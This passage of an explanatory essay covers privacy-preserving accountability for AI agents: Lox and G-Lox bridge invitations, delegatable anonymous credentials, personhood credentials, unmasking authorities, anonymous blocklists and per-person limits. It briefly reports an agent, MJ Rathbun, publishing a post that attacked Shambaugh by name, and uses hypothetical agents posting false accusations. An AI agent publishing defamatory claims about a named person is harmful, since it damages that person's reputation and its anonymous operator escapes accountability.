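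This penalty works only if Ben and Carla share something that Carla's misconduct destroys. A false accusation by A2 wouldn't damage anything Ana needs, so Lox's method wouldn't penalize her for it. The penalty also affects everyone else who uses those bridges. Salmon can move groups of friends to separate servers after a blockage, but Lox cannot, because it has no record of who the friends are.

If the police seized the Lox server, they could block every bridge but would not find a record of who invited whom. This protection requires the server to have published its signing keys in advance. Otherwise, it could secretly use a different key for each user and recognize them when they came back. Lox cannot stop a censor from watching a known bridge and noting who connects to it.

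*G-Lox* (Chen and Hopper, 2026) addresses another weakness of Lox, which relies on bridges to detect when a censor has blocked them. A bridge often can't tell, especially if the block affects only one region. In G-Lox, users report the problem, and the system moves a whole group once enough reports arrive. It splits the group records between two servers so that neither can read them alone, but the two operators could uncover the groups if they colluded or if one government controlled both. In the main simulation, G-Lox had a success rate of 74.6% on day 30, compared with 38.9% for Lox.

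The Tor Project's *Lox integration* page describes work on a trial version that its developers hope will become permanent. According to Chen and Hopper, the systems in use still mostly limit how many bridges someone can request.

### Proving a chain without showing its members

Lox hides an invitation, but A2 also needs to prove that its authority comes from a legitimate organization. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out that an ordinary chain of signatures can reveal an organization's structure. It suggests delegatable anonymous credentials, which prove that a valid chain exists without showing who is in it.

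Researchers have worked on such credentials for nearly two decades. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, describe a recent design in which each new proof absorbs the one before it. With a registry at the start, the running example would work like this:

1. The registry signs a credential for Riverside.
2. Riverside gives Ana narrower permissions, with a proof that its own credential is valid and that hers adds nothing to it.
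3. Ana gives A still narrower permissions and a new proof. This proof confirms that the previous one was valid, so A doesn't need Riverside's signature or a list of earlier signers.
4. A does the same for A2.
5. A2 proves to the website that it may post a notice. The website learns that the chain starts with a registry it trusts and that nobody added authority along the way. It does not learn who the members are or how many there are.

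Earlier designs could hide the members from the website, but A2 still had to handle data whose size or form revealed the length of the chain. That matters if Northgate runs A2 and Riverside doesn't want Northgate to know who the work is ultimately for. Wang and colleagues describe a loan manager who learns which intermediaries supplied the right to borrow and bypasses them to avoid their fees.

In tests with chains of up to 16 steps, the final proof stayed at about 7 kilobytes, and a website could check it in about 36 milliseconds. A version meant to withstand quantum computers needed 158 kilobytes and took about one second per delegation. That is acceptable for one subagent, but for 1,000 subagents launched one after another, the proofs alone would take about 17 minutes.

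Everyone has to trust the registry. A thief with its signing key could create valid chains for companies that don't exist, and websites couldn't spot the fake chains by looking at the signers. The bigger drawback is that after A2 publishes a false accusation, the website can show that A2 had permission to post, but not that the permission came from Riverside.

### One person, a different pseudonym on every site

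Personhood credentials are meant for individuals. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and Jain, 2024) proposes that an issuer check that Ana is a real person, for instance from a tax number or a passport, and give her only one credential. When she joins a website, her phone could combine a secret in the credential with the website's address to produce a pseudonym, and prove that the credential is valid. The same website always receives the same pseudonym, so she can't pose there as two people. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, and the websites can't link these even with the issuer's help.

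Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single body can decide who takes part online. But one person can then hold several credentials. If a website accepts five issuers, Mallory can open five accounts there, which is a far smaller problem than 10,000 accounts. He can also pay other people to verify accounts and hand them over to his agents. Adler and colleagues call such operations "authentication farms", and would make credentials expire or require holders to verify themselves again from time to time.

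The best-known attempt to extend this idea to agents comes from World, a company Sam Altman co-founded. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a toolkit that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to agents, which can then prove that they act for a unique human. A spokesperson quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, said a platform could let someone run several agents and still apply one limit across all of them. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company has since begun offering such checks to banks.

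However, World has struggled to get ordinary people to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Its app reached more than 150 countries in October, but according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people still have to visit an Orb, the company's eye-scanning device, to prove that they are human. A website that required an Orb scan today would turn away many honest visitors. Adler and colleagues do not think credentials that prove someone is human need to use biometrics.

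### Penalties when nobody can see the name

Nobody can single out a sponsor or principal for a penalty unless somebody can link an act to them. Designers have three main ways to keep some penalties without publishing names, and each requires people to trust somebody.

**A designated authority can unmask a signer.** A2's post can include Riverside's name in encrypted form, with a proof that the name is genuine. The website stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If the post turns out to be a false accusation, the victim can ask the authority to decrypt the name. The victim can then sue Riverside, and a platform can penalize Riverside's sponsor if it knows who the sponsor is. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes credentials that a third party can open in this way.

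The authority has to refuse improper requests, and a government could order it to name a critic. A thief who stole its key could unmask the signer of every stored post, including posts from years ago. One protection is to split the key among five organizations so that any three must cooperate. If each has a 10% chance of a breach, and the breaches are independent, the chance that a thief gets three or more parts is:

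10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

With a single key holder, it would be 10%. But splitting the key doesn't protect anyone from a government that can give orders to three of the five holders, so the holders should be in different countries.

**Anonymous blocklists.** A website can ban a pseudonym without knowing whose it is. Adler and colleagues note that a service could keep out someone who broke its rules, because a personhood credential produces the same pseudonym every time. If Ana's agents all use her credential, the ban covers A, A2 and any replacement she launches. In a more private design, Ana would use a new pseudonym at each visit and prove that none of the banned ones were hers, so the website couldn't connect her posts to one another.

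This scheme relies on the issuer to give each person only one credential. If someone bribes or hacks the issuer, banned users can get new credentials and return. A government that runs the issuer could also refuse credentials to its opponents. A stolen blocklist would reveal only pseudonyms, though people might still be identified by what they wrote. The sanction is weak because the victim receives nothing and the ban applies to only one website. Mallory could publish one false accusation on each of 100 websites before being banned from all of them.

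**Limits on use per person.** A website could allow each person three posts a day, however many agents they run. Moltbook's first-day limit of three posts applied to each agent, so it did little to restrict someone who ran many agents. A limit per person would have allowed them three posts in total, or 15 if they had credentials from five issuers.

Such limits need no investigation and no list of offenders, but they fail if the issuer gives credentials to people who don't exist. A government could order the issuer to make thousands of these for a propaganda campaign, and a hacker could create them for spam. Limits also do little about a single serious act, such as the attack on Shambaugh, which was one post.

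An anonymous deposit, or an insurer that keeps the name private, can add some compensation to a ban or a limit.

### Whether operators should have to identify themselves

People harmed by agents have good reason to want to know who operates them. The agent MJ Rathbun named Shambaugh in a post, but the agent's operator wrote, "I'm not going to tell you who I am." In another post, thinkingaides argues that honest operators have nothing to lose by identifying themselves, that AI "doesn't have a right to privacy", and that agents need stricter checks than people do because they don't share the worries about reputation and lawsuits that restrain most of us.

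Ana has privacy to protect, even though A does not. Flanagan mentions people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and others who use them to look for affordable housing, manage an illness or find out whether they can afford to retire. None of them is doing anything wrong. Adler and colleagues add that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments express opinions without fear of retribution.

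Whistleblowers are a harder case because they make accusations. Suppose a nurse uses an agent to publish evidence that a hospital overcharges its patients. If the nurse's identity is sealed, the hospital could claim defamation mainly to learn the nurse's name. At first, its request would look much like Shambaugh's. The unmasking authority should therefore ask for evidence that the statement is false and harmful, and let the nurse respond anonymously before it decides. This would delay justice for real victims of defamation, but revealing every name on request would deter many people from making true accusations.

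Even a careful authority can't protect a dissident from courts that punish dissent. The dissident needs a credential that nobody can open to identify them, or at least an authority abroad. A website that accepts such credentials can still remove a false post and ban its author, but some victims of false posts will never find out whom to sue.

As with delegation chains, the strictest checks should probably apply only to risky acts. Agents that move large sums or publish claims about named people should normally carry a sealed identity, with exceptions for services that protect their sources, such as tip lines. Ordinary posts need only a limit per person and a way to ban repeat offenders. Under this rule, Shambaugh could have obtained a name if the blog's host had required a sealed identity, and Ana could look for a new job without telling every website that she is looking.

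The table compares four ways of keeping the record.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Who can trace an act | Sanctions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tree | Who invited whom, and often who works with whom | Anyone, as far as the sponsor's account; a real name only if the account shows one | Warnings, lost invitations, bans and public pressure; lawsuits if there is a real name |
| Platform-held tree | Nothing, unless the records leak | The platform, and anyone who can compel or hack it | The same, but with less public pressure |
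| Sealed identity | That a verified principal exists | The unmasking authority, and anyone who can compel or hack it | Bans and limits at once; lawsuits and sponsor penalties after unmasking |
| Anonymous credential | That a valid chain or a unique person exists | Nobody, unless other clues give the person away | Bans on one website, limits per person and loss of an anonymous deposit |
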